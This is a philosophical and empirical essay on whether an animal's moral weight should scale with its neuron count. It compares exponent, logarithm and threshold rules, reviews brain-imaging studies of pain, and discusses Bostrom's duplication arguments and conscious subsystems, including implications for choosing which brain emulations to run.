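With an exponent of 0, every animal has the same weight as a human. This fits a view in which each animal is a single subject whose worst pain takes up its whole experience, however few neurons produce it. Reducing Suffering describes this as treating the animal as a unified agent with its own utility function, a scale of how good or bad things are for it. An exponent of 0 gives even a worm full weight, so anyone who uses it needs separate evidence about which animals are sentient.

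With an exponent of 0.5, weight grows with the square root of the neuron count, so an animal with 100 times as many neurons gets ten times the weight. This makes sense if extra neurons bring diminishing returns. A large brain may use many of its neurons to move a large body or to see in finer detail. Reducing Suffering adds that evolution has made small brains more efficient, so they should probably get more weight than their share of neurons would give them. This is a good argument for an exponent below 1, but it would support 0.3 or 0.8 just as well as 0.5. Grilo uses 0.5 as a best guess and doesn't derive it from any account of how brains work.

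If the exponent is above 1, moral weight grows faster than neuron count. Someone might defend this by saying that feeling comes from interactions between neurons, but counting actual connections gives an exponent of only about 1.02, which is practically linear. Counting all possible pairs would give *a* = 2, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons (ten neurons form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950). However, each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. Under the square rule, a human would have nearly 400 billion times as many synapses as a fly, but the actual gap in synapses is only slightly larger than the gap in neurons.

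Budolfson and Spears defend *a* = 2 differently, saying that it arguably captures a common view of how animals compare with humans and that it stops insects from dominating every calculation. Both are reasons to like the results, but neither is evidence about whether a fly in pain feels so little. The choice of *a* has large effects on policy. Suppose the birds of one species lose a million years of life in total to climate change, and each bird has 150 million neurons. If the birds live as well by their own standards as humans do by theirs, this is as bad as losing about 1,700 years of human life when *a* = 1 and three years when *a* = 2.

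Some decisions hardly depend on the exponent applied to neuron count. Alexander, whom Shriver quotes, estimated that a cow yields 405,000 calories of meat and a chicken 3,000, so it takes 135 chickens to replace one cow. For the same number of calories, the animals killed for beef have less total moral weight than those killed for chicken unless one cow counts for more than 135 chickens. A cow has roughly 3 billion neurons, about 14 times as many as a chicken, so it counts for fewer than 135 chickens at any exponent below about 1.9.

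### Logarithms and thresholds

Some people prefer a logarithm to a power law, so that each tenfold increase in neurons adds the same amount of moral weight. The base-10 logarithm of the neuron count is 2.5 for the worm, 5.1 for the fly, 7.8 for the mouse and 10.9 for the human, so a fly gets almost half the moral weight of a human. In a Reddit question session in 2015, MacAskill gave the logarithm of neural mass as a best guess, but soon realised that it fitted badly with his intuitions about insects.

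The logarithm also has a technical fault, because the relative weights it gives depend on the unit. If we count neurons in millions, the human scores 4.9, the mouse 1.8 and the fly less than zero. A power law gives the same ratios whether we count neurons one by one or in millions. To use a logarithm, we would have to justify counting in single neurons, and it's hard to see how we could.

A threshold rule gives zero weight to any animal with fewer than some minimum number of neurons. It reflects the idea that a handful of cells can't form the machinery that feeling requires. Budolfson and Spears include versions in which insects get zero weight. In one of these, fish also get zero, while mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians get ten times their linear weight.

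A single neuron probably feels nothing, so feeling plausibly requires some minimum number, but nobody knows what it is. In *Prioritise soil animals over farmed invertebrates?* (2025), Grilo reports that the economist Bryan Caplan draws the line between cows and humans, while many effective altruists may draw it between nematodes and shrimp. Grilo worries that people choose whichever threshold supports what they already believed. More fundamentally, Shriver argues that if a certain number of neurons matters only because some mental ability requires it, we could look for the ability and ignore the count.

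### Insects and farmed animals

People often judge a weighting rule by what it implies about familiar animals, but it can have surprising implications for insects. The table below uses round figures of 3 billion neurons for a cow, 200 million for a chicken and 100,000 for a small insect such as an ant or termite.

| Rule | Chickens equal to one cow | Insects equal to one chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 1.1 | 1.7 |
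| Square root (*a* = 0.5) | 3.9 | 45 |
| Linear (*a* = 1) | 15 | 2,000 |
| Square (*a* = 2) | 225 | 4 million |

Someone who feels that a cow matters a little more than a chicken will be drawn to the logarithm or the square root of neuron count. But the logarithm implies that two ants outweigh a chicken, and the square root implies that 45 ants matter as much as one chicken. Few people who propose these rules believe either conclusion.

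The choice of rule matters for farming because there are so many insects. Grilo's population figures imply about 5 million soil ants and termites for every farmed cow or chicken. If farming affects only a tenth of them, that is 500,000 insects per farmed animal. Together they have 250 times the weight of one chicken under the linear rule, 11,000 times under the square root and about 300,000 times under the logarithm, but only an eighth of its weight under the square (*a* = 2). Even if we divided the insects' weight by ten because they may not be sentient, they would still outweigh the chicken 25 to 1 under the linear rule. So a person who cares about all these animals should judge a farming policy mainly by its effects on insects if weight is linear, and mainly by its effects on chickens if weight follows the square.

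Grilo finds a similar switch for whole populations. Soil animals have more welfare at stake than humans for exponents up to 1.24, and less from 1.25 upwards. These figures assume that the average soil animal's life is somewhat worse than neutral, which Grilo presents as a guess. If its life were ten times closer to neutral, the switch would come at an exponent of about 1.1. A small change in the exponent, which nobody knows how to measure, therefore affects the conclusion more than large errors in the other inputs.

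### When we don't know the exponent

It might seem reasonable to use the linear rule as a compromise, since some people favour a higher exponent and others a lower one. But if we average the weights, the low exponents count for far more than the high ones. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that *a* = 1 and a 50% chance that *a* = 0. The fly's expected weight is

0.5 × 1/610,000 + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.5

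The linear hypothesis adds almost nothing to this total. If we had averaged the exponents instead, we would have got *a* = 0.5 and a weight of 1/780. High exponents can't balance the low ones, because they can only reduce a weight that is already close to zero. If we consider every exponent from 0 to 2 equally likely, the average exponent is 1, but the fly's expected weight is about 1/27, more than 20,000 times its linear weight.

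The obvious objection is that the most speculative view then determines the result. When people spread their confidence over a few hypotheses, they rarely give any of them less than a few percent, even without evidence for it. Here a 1% chance that *a* = 0 is enough to give the fly an expected weight of 1/100. To keep the fly within twice its linear weight, we would have to put that chance below about 1 in 610,000. The formula also allows negative exponents. One could argue that simple minds suffer more because they can't understand that a pain will end. A 1% chance that *a* = −0.5 would give one fly the expected weight of about eight humans.

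Defenders of small animals can answer that ignoring a hypothesis means giving it zero probability, which also takes a lot of confidence. They are right that nobody can be 99.9998% sure the fly's weight is anywhere near as low as the linear rule implies. But a made-up probability is a poor basis for a decision when the whole answer depends on it.

Averaging across moral views can also give contradictory answers, depending on the unit of measurement. Brian Tomasik, who writes Reducing Suffering, shows this in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*. In his example, we can help either two elephants or one human. We think it equally likely that all animals count the same or that weight depends on brain size, in which case an elephant counts for a quarter of a human. If we set the value of helping the human at 1, helping the elephants is worth 2 on the first view and 1/2 on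 the second. The average is 5/4, so we should help the elephants. If we instead set the value of helping the two elephants at 1, helping the human is worth 1/2 on the first view and 2 on the second. The average is again 5/4, so we should help the human.

The same thing happens when we compare emulations of a fly and a mouse. Suppose again that *a* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that an emulation has the same weight as its animal. Even with the same beliefs about brains, the result depends on which species' weight we fix. If we fix the weight of a human, both animals have an expected weight of about 0.5, so one fly run is about as bad as one mouse run. If we fix the weight of a mouse, it takes two fly runs to equal a mouse run. If we fix the weight of a fly, it takes about 250 fly runs.

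*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* proposes fixing the human value, because we know our own experiences directly and are uncertain about how other animals compare. This is sensible, but it favours small brains more than any other choice, so it won't reassure anyone who already doubted the fly's expected weight of 0.5. *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* argues that the problem doesn't affect the method Rethink Priorities used for its own estimates, although some other ways of averaging would be wrong.

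We could use the median weight instead of the average. As a commenter notes in *Is the two-envelope problem, as you understand it, a problem for anything*, medians don't change with the unit. If every exponent from 0 to 2 is equally likely, the median is *a* = 1 and the fly gets its linear weight of 1/610,000. But the median ignores how extreme the other possibilities are, so a 49% chance that a fly matters as much as a human would not change it.

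Budolfson and Spears suggest that it may be better to check whether a decision changes across the reasonable range of exponents than to settle on one. A team choosing between emulating a fly and a mouse can do this easily. One mouse run has the same moral weight as one fly run if *a* = 0, about 22 if *a* = 0.5, 500 if *a* = 1 and 250,000 if *a* = 2. If the team expects to run the mouse emulation once or the fly emulation ten times, the fly would do less harm at any of the last three exponents. If it expects a million fly runs instead of ten, the mouse would do less harm at every exponent in the range.

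## Testing whether more neurons make pain more intense

Every weighting rule with an exponent above zero assumes that a brain with more neurons can feel more. Shriver looked for evidence of this in brain scans and arguments about how brains work, and found little. Shriver holds that moral weight depends entirely on good and bad feelings, so extra neurons should matter only if they make those feelings more intense.

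Shriver concludes that neuron count is a poor proxy for moral weight on its own but belongs in a combined score with signs of particular mental abilities. Economists usually give animals no weight at all, and weighting a pig by its neuron count is probably more accurate than that. Shriver admits that this is a low standard. Giving every animal the same weight as a human would also meet it, as would asking the public to pick the weights.

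### Brain structure and sensitivity to pain

Humans are the obvious animals to study because they can say how much something hurts. Researchers can't count the neurons in a living person, so they use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to measure the thickness or volume of grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's neurons.

In one study Shriver cites, Erpelding and colleagues (2012) measured the temperatures at which heat and cold became painful for 80 healthy people, then scanned their brains. Heat began to hurt at 45.3 °C on average, and cold at 11.7 °C. People who were more sensitive tended to have a thicker primary somatosensory cortex, the region that maps sensations from the body. *Correlations between Brain Cortical Thickness and Cutaneous Pain Thresholds Are Atypical* points out that the team looked only at regions chosen in advance. That later study searched the whole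 cortex and also found a link between thicker cortex and greater sensitivity in healthy people, but it was in a different region, and people with migraine didn't show it.

Two somewhat larger studies found the opposite. Emerson, Zeidan and colleagues (2014), in *Pain sensitivity is inversely related to regional grey matter density*, pooled brain scans of 116 healthy volunteers who had rated the pain of a 49 °C stimulus. Volunteers who gave higher ratings had less dense grey matter in several regions, including the left primary somatosensory cortex, and no region showed the reverse. Kotikalapudi, Kincses and colleagues (2023), in *Brain morphology predicts individual sensitivity to pain*, trained a model to predict pain thresholds from cortical thickness in 131 people at three centres. The model explained 13 percent of the variation between people. More sensitive people had thinner cortex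 in the three regions that predicted sensitivity most reliably.

Other researchers found no clear link in either direction. Alshuft, Condon and colleagues (2016), in *Cerebral Cortical Thickness in Chronic Pain Due to Knee Osteoarthritis*, found no relation between cortical thickness and sensitivity in 70 people with and without arthritis. *The association between areas of secondary hyperalgesia and volumes of the caudate* measured how far heightened sensitivity spread around a heated patch of skin in 121 healthy men. The results didn't fit the earlier finding that less grey matter goes with more pain.

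Pain sensitivity may depend more on how brain regions relate to one another than on how big they are. In *Predicting Individual Pain Thresholds From Morphological Connectivity Using Structural MRI*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of predicting pain thresholds in 221 healthy people. Predictions based on how similar the grey matter was in each pair of 90 brain regions were better than predictions based on the regions' volumes. In *A corticospinal signature for interindividual pain sensitivity*, Lin, Guo and colleagues predicted sensitivity from a pattern of connectivity between the brain and the spinal cord.

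### Chronic pain

Long-term pain is usually associated with less grey matter. *A systematic review of brain health in adults with chronic pain* (Lee, Al‐Dahwi and colleagues, 2025) found 132 studies that compared the grey matter of patients and healthy people. In 89 of them the patients had less, in 12 they had more, and in 27 they had less in some regions and more in others. Most studies in the review were small and at some risk of bias.

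Stricter analyses find a weaker effect. Henn, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Structural imaging studies of patients with chronic pain*, combined 103 experiments with 5,075 participants. They found no significant difference after the standard correction for testing many parts of the brain at once, though a looser analysis found subtle, scattered changes. *Convergent structural brain alterations in chronic pain* reanalysed scans of 401 patients and found only small, localised thinning.

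The type of pain matters as well. Bhatt, Haddad and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping Brain Structure Variability in Chronic Pain*, used scans of almost 22,000 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. People with chronic pain had a smaller cortical surface on average, but those with chronic headaches had thicker cortex. *Brain imaging-wide exploration of site-specific pain* used genetic data and also linked headache to thicker cortex in several regions.

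Years of pain might shrink the brain, or people with less tissue in certain places might be more prone to pain. *Reduced Cortical Surface Area in the Frontal Operculum* supports the second explanation for one region. It followed about 5,750 people who had no chronic pain when they were scanned, about a fifth of whom developed it over the next few years. Those with a smaller right frontal operculum, part of the cortex towards the front of the brain, were more likely to develop it. Neither explanation fits the idea that more brain tissue means more pain.

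None of these studies measured neuron number, though. Shriver cites an experiment in which 20 minutes of painful stimulation over eight days increased grey matter in several brain regions in healthy people. They can't have grown that many neurons in eight days, so the scans must have detected some other change. *Repetitive T1 Imaging Influences Gray Matter Volume Estimations in Structural Brain Imaging* found that estimates of local volume rose in some places and fell in others between scans of the same volunteers.

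### Brain activity during pain

A more direct test is to measure brain activity while a person is in pain. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, which roughly follow the activity of neurons. When a person's pain gets worse, activity usually rises in several regions, including the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula. One possible explanation is that pain gets worse because more neurons are active.

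In four studies with 114 participants, Wager and colleagues (2013) used machine learning to find a more complicated pattern of brain activity that shows whether someone is in acute physical pain. It was more than 90 percent accurate. According to *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation*, it distinguished pain from harmless warmth, waiting for pain, remembering pain and the distress of social rejection in 90 to 100 percent of people tested. An opiate painkiller greatly weakened the pattern. Shriver stresses that the pattern includes falls in activity as well as rises, so a program that added up activity across the brain would miss half of what identifies pain.

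The pattern is much worse at showing who is in more pain. In *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity and underlying fMRI brain activation* (2022), Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues applied heat of 48 °C to 101 people, whose average pain ratings ranged from 0.07 to 10 out of 10. The scans could distinguish 47 °C from 48 °C within a person. But people who reported severe pain showed no more brain activity than those who reported almost none, and the strength of Wager's pattern had almost no correlation with their ratings (0.002). This agrees with Shriver's claim that researchers can't use the amount of activity to compare one person's pain with another's.

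That claim now needs correcting, because people whose brains respond more strongly to the same painful stimulus do tend to report more pain. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) found this for laser heat, contact heat and pressure. Their paper, *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, analysed six sets of scans from 1,046 people in China, the United States and South Korea. Negative correlations appeared in only a few brain areas and were generally weaker. They calculated that researchers would need about 280 people to detect half of the correlations reliably, which probably explains why Hoeppli and colleagues found none with 101 people.

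So more brain activity goes with more pain, even when comparing different people. But the strongest correlations were around 0.4, which leaves about 84 percent of the variation unexplained. One of the regions was the cerebellum, and some people born without one still have conscious experiences, so activity that tracks pain doesn't necessarily produce it. A stronger response also doesn't require a larger brain, because the same number of neurons could fire more often.

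### Why human differences are too small

Even if moral weight were proportional to neuron count, the relationship would be hard to detect in these studies. The usual count of 86 billion neurons comes from the brains of four men, and the standard deviation among them was about 9 percent. A man one standard deviation above the average would have a welfare range 9 percent wider than average under the linear rule, or about 5 percent wider under the square root rule. Differences that small would be lost in the variation among people's pain ratings, which run from almost 0 to 10 for the same stimulus.

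A deeper problem is that in two of the data sets Zhang and colleagues analysed, 10 on the rating scale meant the strongest sensation imaginable. Suppose one person's worst possible pain is twice as bad as another's, and a burn causes each of them half of their own worst pain. Both will rate it 5, even though it hurts the first person twice as much. The scale can show that someone is sensitive to heat, but not that their whole range of pain is wider, which is what a weighting rule is supposed to predict.

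The linear rule implies that a mouse's worst pain is 500 times as bad as a fly's, while an exponent of zero implies that the two are equally bad. Yet both rules predict almost the same results for a few hundred human volunteers. Shriver is right that brain scans don't support the idea that more neurons mean more pain, but they aren't strong evidence against it either, at least for comparisons between species.

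### Adding neurons without changing the circuit

Shriver also asks what an extra neuron could contribute. On the simplest version of the linear rule, each neuron carries its own bit of suffering. Shriver objects that a neuron receives signals and either fires or doesn't, whether it is in a pain circuit or a pleasure circuit. If we moved it from one to the other, it could work as before. Nothing about the neuron by itself makes it more likely to add suffering than pleasure, so its importance must come from the circuit around it.

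Perhaps each neuron instead adds to the capacity of the whole system. To test this idea, Shriver imagines a network of 8 neurons that turns two inputs into one output, then replaces one of its direct connections with a chain of five neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire. The network now has 13 neurons, 62.5 percent more than before, but it still gives the same output for every input. The linear rule would give it 62.5 percent more moral weight, and the square root rule 27 percent more. Shriver finds these increases implausible and adds that no observation of the network's behaviour could confirm them.

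The example is most convincing to functionalists, who think that a mental state depends on what causes it and how it affects behaviour and other mental states. Someone who thinks consciousness is a physical property of neurons could insist that the five relays add some consciousness. But if only living cells have that property, software can't suffer, and there is no welfare reason to emulate small brains first.

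Real brains contain few idle neurons. Neurons use a lot of energy, so evolution tends to remove useless ones, and a developing brain prunes those it doesn't need. Defenders of neuron counts can therefore say that the relay chain is unrealistic, because in real animals more neurons usually mean more processing. Shriver accepts that this gives their view some credence.

However, a neuron can be useful without making pain any worse. Pruning gives us reason to think that each of the elephant's 251 billion cerebellar neurons is useful, as are the thousands in a fly's visual system, but not that they contribute to feeling. The reply therefore supports the link between neurons and processing, which was never the weakest part of the argument. Shriver also points out that many circuits of different sizes could do exactly the same job without any of them containing a useless relay.

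The effect of a signal also depends on how the next neuron responds to it. One input may be enough to make a neuron fire every time, while another raises the chance by only 10 percent. Ten active neurons could therefore be enough to trigger an emergency response in one brain, while another brain might require ten thousand. Survival depends on the animal responding appropriately, and it isn't obvious why natural selection would make the feeling more intense when more cells are involved.

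Shriver describes a further argument by Visak, that a beetle in a bird's beak might feel as bad as a human in a tiger's jaws. If feelings represent how good or bad a situation is for an animal's survival and reproduction, compared with its alternatives, then the beetle and the human are doing equally badly. The argument works only if both brains turn the same relative danger into the same strength of feeling, which nobody has shown. The linear rule needs an equally unproven assumption about neurons.

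### Thresholds and finer discrimination

Neuron number could still matter in some ways. The least controversial is that an animal needs a minimum number of neurons to feel pain at all, which is the idea behind threshold rules. Shriver suggests that pain requires at least some representation of the body, some way to register intensity and some connection to behaviour, and all of these take neurons.

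But a threshold bears only on whether an animal is sentient. It gives no reason to think that neurons beyond it make pain more intense. Neuron count is also not a good guide to which abilities an animal has. Rethink Priorities notes that bees, with under a million neurons, can use one sense to recognise an object they know from another, adapt flexibly to new tasks, and play. Researchers once thought that such abilities needed a large brain.

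Larger brains might also make finer distinctions. Shriver separates the sensory part of an experience from how good or bad it feels. One person may notice more flavours in a blueberry than another without enjoying it more. Similarly, an animal with a large body may need extra neurons to locate a pain precisely, but that precision doesn't make the pain more intense. The more relevant ability is what Birch, Schnell and Clayton call evaluative richness, which means taking many inputs into account, and being sensitive to small differences between them, when judging how good or bad something is.

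The philosopher Henry Shevlin, in an unpublished draft that Shriver discusses, describes two possible effects of adding this kind of richness. Suppose a fly can distinguish 10 levels of pain and a mouse 1,000. On the compression account, the mouse's extra levels subdivide the same range, much as adding millimetre marks to a ruler doesn't make it longer, so the fly's worst pain is as bad as the mouse's. On the expansion account, the extra levels extend the range. If every level is an equal step, the mouse's worst pain is 100 times as bad as the fly's.

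Shriver sees no particular reason to prefer either account. Expansion needs the extra assumption that one step feels equally large to both animals, and it's hard to think of a test for that. Hoeppli and colleagues found that fine discrimination and strong pain don't always go together in humans. When the temperature rose from 43 °C, the least pain-sensitive people needed the largest change before they reported a difference. When it fell from 49 °C, the most sensitive people needed the largest change before they found the heat less unpleasant. The second result may only mean that their ratings were already near the top of the scale, but it's a reason not to treat sharper discrimination as a sign of worse pain.

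### Intelligence and suffering

Another argument is that animals with more neurons are more intelligent, and that more intelligent animals have more moral weight. The first premise is roughly true for mammals and birds, but the second is much weaker. Intelligence usually means something like the ability to think abstractly or to use knowledge to change one's surroundings, and an animal could get better at that without feeling anything more strongly. We don't apply the second premise to people either. Shriver cites the philosopher Peter Singer's point that few of us would dismiss the pain of a child, or of someone with a cognitive impairment, because of a low score on an intelligence test.

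Intelligence may well deepen some suffering, because a person can dread an operation for weeks and resent it for years. But dread mostly adds bad moments. It can raise the total suffering in a life without making the worst moment worse, and only the worst moment affects the welfare range.

Intelligence can also blunt pain, since people can remind themselves that the pain will end. Shriver cites experiments from the 1970s on mental strategies for reducing pain. Shriver suggests that an animal with very few neurons may be unable to suffer, and that over some middle range more neurons may allow more suffering. If greater intelligence then starts to blunt pain, the animals that suffer most intensely could be those with intermediate neuron counts. No weighting rule with a single exponent allows for this, because a power law either always rises or always falls.

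### The share of neurons that are active

Brian Tomasik has suggested that the share of a brain's neurons active during pain could matter more than how many are active. Suppose an injury activates 10 percent of a fly's 140,000 neurons and 1 percent of a mouse's 70 million. The mouse then has 50 times as many active neurons, but the fly's share is ten times as large. If share determines intensity, the fly's pain would be more intense. These percentages are invented, since nobody has made this comparison between the two animals.

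The idea that pain is more intense when an injury activates a larger share of an animal's neurons fits the intuition that pain is worst when it crowds out everything else. Shriver thinks the same kind of objection may apply to it as to the linear rule, because we can add neurons that have nothing to do with pain. About two thirds of the neurons that lie wholly within a fly's brain are in visual areas. Removing them would blind the fly and, if they play no part in pain, nearly triple the share of the remaining neurons that an injury activates. The rule would then imply that the same injury hurt the fly almost three times as much, even though its pain circuits hadn't changed.

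## Testing whether a larger brain holds more experience

Even if extra neurons don't make any single pain sharper, a large brain could still contain more pain than a small one, just as two people with headaches have more pain between them than either has alone. Brain scans and pain ratings can't test this claim because they track how intense a pain is, not how much of it there is, so people who make the claim rely on thought experiments.

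### Two brains in the same state

In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences (Duplication) or share one (Unification). He defends Duplication, mainly by showing what Unification would imply.

Suppose someone plans to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so pain is no reason not to make it. Torture would also add no pain if an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed somewhere else. Bostrom considers it quite likely that the universe is infinite. If it is, chance will have produced every possible human brain state somewhere, so under Unification nobody could cause any pain.

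The other argument is about evidence. The faint radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers with faulty instruments will measure 3.1 instead. We can trust our own reading because far more observers get the right answer than a wrong one. But if identical experiences count only once, seeing 3.1 is as common as seeing 2.7, and our reading is no longer evidence of the actual temperature.

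Both arguments against Unification are based on its consequences, not on anyone having detected a second experience. Bostrom accepts this and suggests that the consequences may be part of what it means to say there are two experiences. That is enough for someone running emulations, who mainly needs to know whether to count the second run. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, other things being equal. A thousand identical runs of a fly emulation would then produce a thousand times as much experience as one run, if they produced any.

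### Where the second experience begins

To apply Duplication to a single large brain, we need to know what turns one experience into two. Here Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would have experiences. We take such a computer and split each of its copper wires lengthwise:

1. Current flows along the wire.
2. We imagine a flat plane running down the middle of the wire. No current happens to cross it.
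3. We slide a thin insulating sheet into the plane.
4. We cut along the sheet and move the two halves far apart.

After we do the same to every memory cell and logic gate, there are two computers and two streams of experience. Imagining a plane changes nothing, and step 4 only moves apart two halves that already work separately. So the second stream must begin at step 3. The sheet changed what would have happened in other circumstances, even though it blocked no current. Before it was inserted, current would have flowed through the lower half of the wire if something had obstructed the upper half, but now each half responds only to its own inputs.

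This counts against the simplest argument from size. Before step 3, the computer contained twice as much copper as either half does afterwards, but it had only one experience. On Bostrom's account, extra material adds experience only if it operates independently. The exponent that links neuron count to moral weight would therefore be 0 for a single unified brain of any size.

Someone could object that adding a sheet which blocks no current can't double anyone's pain. If so, the two halves together have only as much experience as the original, so each has half, and doubling the thickness of the wires doubles the experience. This gives an exponent of 1. But it also means that thicker wires would make an emulated mouse suffer more without changing any of its calculations, which is harder to believe than Bostrom's conclusion.

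### Fractions of an experience

Bostrom also imagines separating the two halves of the computer gradually. Suppose we double every logic gate but merge each pair's outputs before they reach the next gate. The computer has twice as many gates but still only one experience, because a single gate is too simple to feel anything. If we let longer stretches of the circuit run in parallel before they merge, eventually a stretch is large enough and separate for long enough to produce experience by itself, so part of the experience exists twice.

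Real brains may rarely pass this test. Chittka and Niven note that large brains contain many repeated circuits, which add precision and detail. But if the outputs of those circuits soon merge, the repetition is more like Bostrom's doubled gates than like a second brain.

Unreliable parts could produce a different kind of fractional experience. Suppose each of a computer's logic gates gives the right output only 99 percent of the time, but on one run they all happen to get it right. If the gates were perfectly reliable, the computer would be running the program, but if they were purely random, it would only be imitating the program by accident, and Bostrom thinks there would be no experience. Since it's implausible that experience appears suddenly at some point in between, he suggests that its quantity rises gradually with reliability, and a fairly unreliable computer might produce 0.85 of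 a mind. Its pain would feel exactly the same as a whole mind's, but there would be less of it.

Neurons are noisy, so a larger brain might come closer to a whole mind by averaging out the noise, but this benefit shrinks quickly. If three gates that are each 99 percent reliable vote on an output, the majority is right 99.97 percent of the time, so more gates can add at most 0.03 percentage points. The exponent relating experience to brain size would therefore fall towards 0 as brains grew.

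### From copies to large brains

In *Sentience and brain size*, Tomasik (2009) applied Bostrom's thought experiment to animals. In 2012, Tomasik still found it compelling but remained undecided. A later essay by Tomasik adds a biological version. A surgeon moves half of someone's brain into a body whose own brain has died, and both people recover with some loss of ability. Most of us would say that the two people matter more than the one did. This case is as ambiguous as the insulating sheet. Each half may already have had its own share of experience, which would support weighting by size, or the surgery may have created a second subject, which would support giving every subject equal weight.

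Tomasik also pictures a human brain of 100 billion neurons as a million "insects" with 100,000 neurons each. In this example, whose numbers Tomasik admits are contrived, about 100,000 of the insects are in some kind of distress at any moment, and a punch in the face raises this to 200,000. The punch therefore adds 100,000 insects' worth of suffering instead of a million, which Tomasik expresses as an exponent of 5/6, because a million to the power of 5/6 is 100,000. But if a punch always puts an extra tenth of the parts in distress, a brain with twice as many parts gains twice as much suffering. The exponent among large brains is then 1, and the 5/6 comes only from comparing one hypothetical human with one insect.

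The bigger problem, which Tomasik also raises, is that the parts of a large brain don't each work like a whole small brain. An insect's brain does everything the insect needs, including responding to injury as something bad. A piece of a rat's brain of similar size may only detect edges or adjust a muscle. When the rat hurts itself, most of these pieces carry on as before, so a rat with a thousand times as many neurons as an insect probably doesn't have a thousand separate experiences of suffering.

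Tomasik guesses that a human matters at most 100 times as much as a cockroach, which has roughly 100,000 times fewer neurons. This gives an exponent of 2/5, so a mouse would count for about 12 flies. The guess summarizes his intuition and doesn't follow from any of the thought experiments.

### Why behaviour might not show the difference

Animals with larger brains could hold more pain without reacting more strongly to injuries, because evolution could hide the difference. If we duplicated an animal's brain and connected both copies to the same senses and muscles, there would be twice as much pain, but the muscles would also receive twice the signal, so the animal would overreact to every scratch. Natural selection could correct this by reducing how much each brain feels after an injury, or by reducing how strongly the muscles respond to a given feeling. If it did only the second, the animal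 would behave as it did with one brain but contain twice the pain.

We can estimate an exponent by guessing how much of the correction happens before the feeling and how much after. With *N* copies of the brain, the signal to the muscles has to fall by a factor of *N* for the animal to behave normally. If the two reductions are equal, each is a factor of √*N*, and the animal feels √*N* times as much pain as it did with one brain, which gives an exponent of 1/2. With four copies, for example, each reduction halves the signal, so the animal feels twice the pain.

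This would justify an exponent of 0.5, but only if the path from injury to movement has exactly two stages. If it has three, because the brain senses the injury and then finds it unpleasant before the animal moves, the exponent is 1/3. If two of the three stages come after the feeling, it is 2/3. There is also no reason to expect natural selection to preserve identical copies. A spare copy would probably take on new work, such as sharper vision, that involves no pain.

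The argument does show a limit of behavioural evidence. If we doubled every pain and pleasure an animal can feel, it would make the same choices, because its choices depend on their relative strength. A fly and a mouse that avoid harm with equal urgency may therefore suffer equally, or one may suffer far more.

### Conscious parts of a brain

A large brain could also hold more experience if some of its parts were conscious without the whole animal knowing. Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, a report for Rethink Priorities, set out the argument like this:

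1. Some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated alone.
2. A part that would be conscious alone is also conscious inside a larger conscious system.
3. Therefore some parts of a brain are conscious.

The philosopher Ned Block's 1978 thought experiment offers some support for the second premise. In it, a billion people in China each do the job of a neuron, using two-way radios, and together they control a body for an hour. If the whole system is conscious, a conscious mind can contain other conscious minds, since the people don't lose consciousness by taking part. Block thought it absurd that the system could be conscious and used the example to argue against functionalism, but some philosophers accept that the system would be conscious.

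The best evidence for the first premise comes from the two halves of the brain. Luke Roelofs points out that we can tell without a theory that one hemisphere can be conscious alone, because some patients have stayed conscious after surgeons removed the other. But mice and humans both have two hemispheres, so counting hemispheres would give them the same number of conscious parts. For neuron count to matter, larger brains must have more of these parts.

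Suppose there is one for every 220 million neurons, the number in a chicken's brain. A human then has about 400 and a chicken has one. Even someone who doubts the argument might have to take it seriously. If we give each premise a probability of 0.2, the expected number of conscious subjects in a human brain is

0.2 × 0.2 × 400 + 0.96 × 1 ≈ 17

If the parts were as small as 10,000 neurons, about the size of the smallest insect brains, a human brain would contain 8.6 million of them. Even with a probability of 0.05 for each premise and another 0.05 that such small parts are conscious, the expected number of subjects would be 1,076.

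If the parts have a fixed size, don't overlap and suffer equally, the exponent is 1. But Roelofs sees no good reason to rule out overlap, and if parts can overlap, there may be no definite number of them. *On Moral Scaling Laws*, an essay from January 2026, shows how quickly the count could grow. Suppose an animal would still be conscious after losing any 3 percent of the small columns of cells in its cortex. Then every set containing the other 97 percent might count as a subject. A cortex with 100 columns has 161,700 such sets, and one with 200 columns has 82 billion. This growth is exponential, so no fixed exponent can describe it. It would also mean a person whose cortex was 1 percent larger than average could outweigh everyone else on Earth, which is a good reason to think that counting overlapping sets means counting the same experience many times.

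### Reasons not to act on the subsystems argument

Fischer and colleagues think the argument misuses consciousness science. Researchers mostly look for brain activity that occurs when people report an experience and not when they report none. Their findings are therefore about brains that can report. A small part of a brain can't report anything, so concluding that it is conscious because it shows similar activity goes well beyond this evidence.

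If a human brain may contain hidden conscious parts, researchers could be wrong to record no experience when a volunteer reports seeing nothing. Any theory that relies on those records could also be wrong. A cluster of 140,000 neurons inside a human brain can't report its experiences any more than a fly can, and unlike a fly, it has no behaviour of its own that we can study.

Fischer and colleagues argue that functionalism doesn't support the first premise either, because it ties consciousness to what a system does rather than to how many neurons it has. Evolution shaped a fly's brain to keep a fly alive and each part of a human brain to contribute to a human, so it's very unlikely that thousands of those parts happen to work like fly brains. Some functions that feeling may require, such as selective attention, also seem to involve bringing information together, so a brain probably doesn't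 perform them thousands of times at once.

Carl Shulman is more sympathetic to the argument. In conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), he expects our moral intuitions to ignore processes we aren't conscious of, such as those in the nerves of the gut. If he is right, the fact that hidden subjects seem absurd is weak evidence against them, but his point doesn't give us any evidence that they exist.

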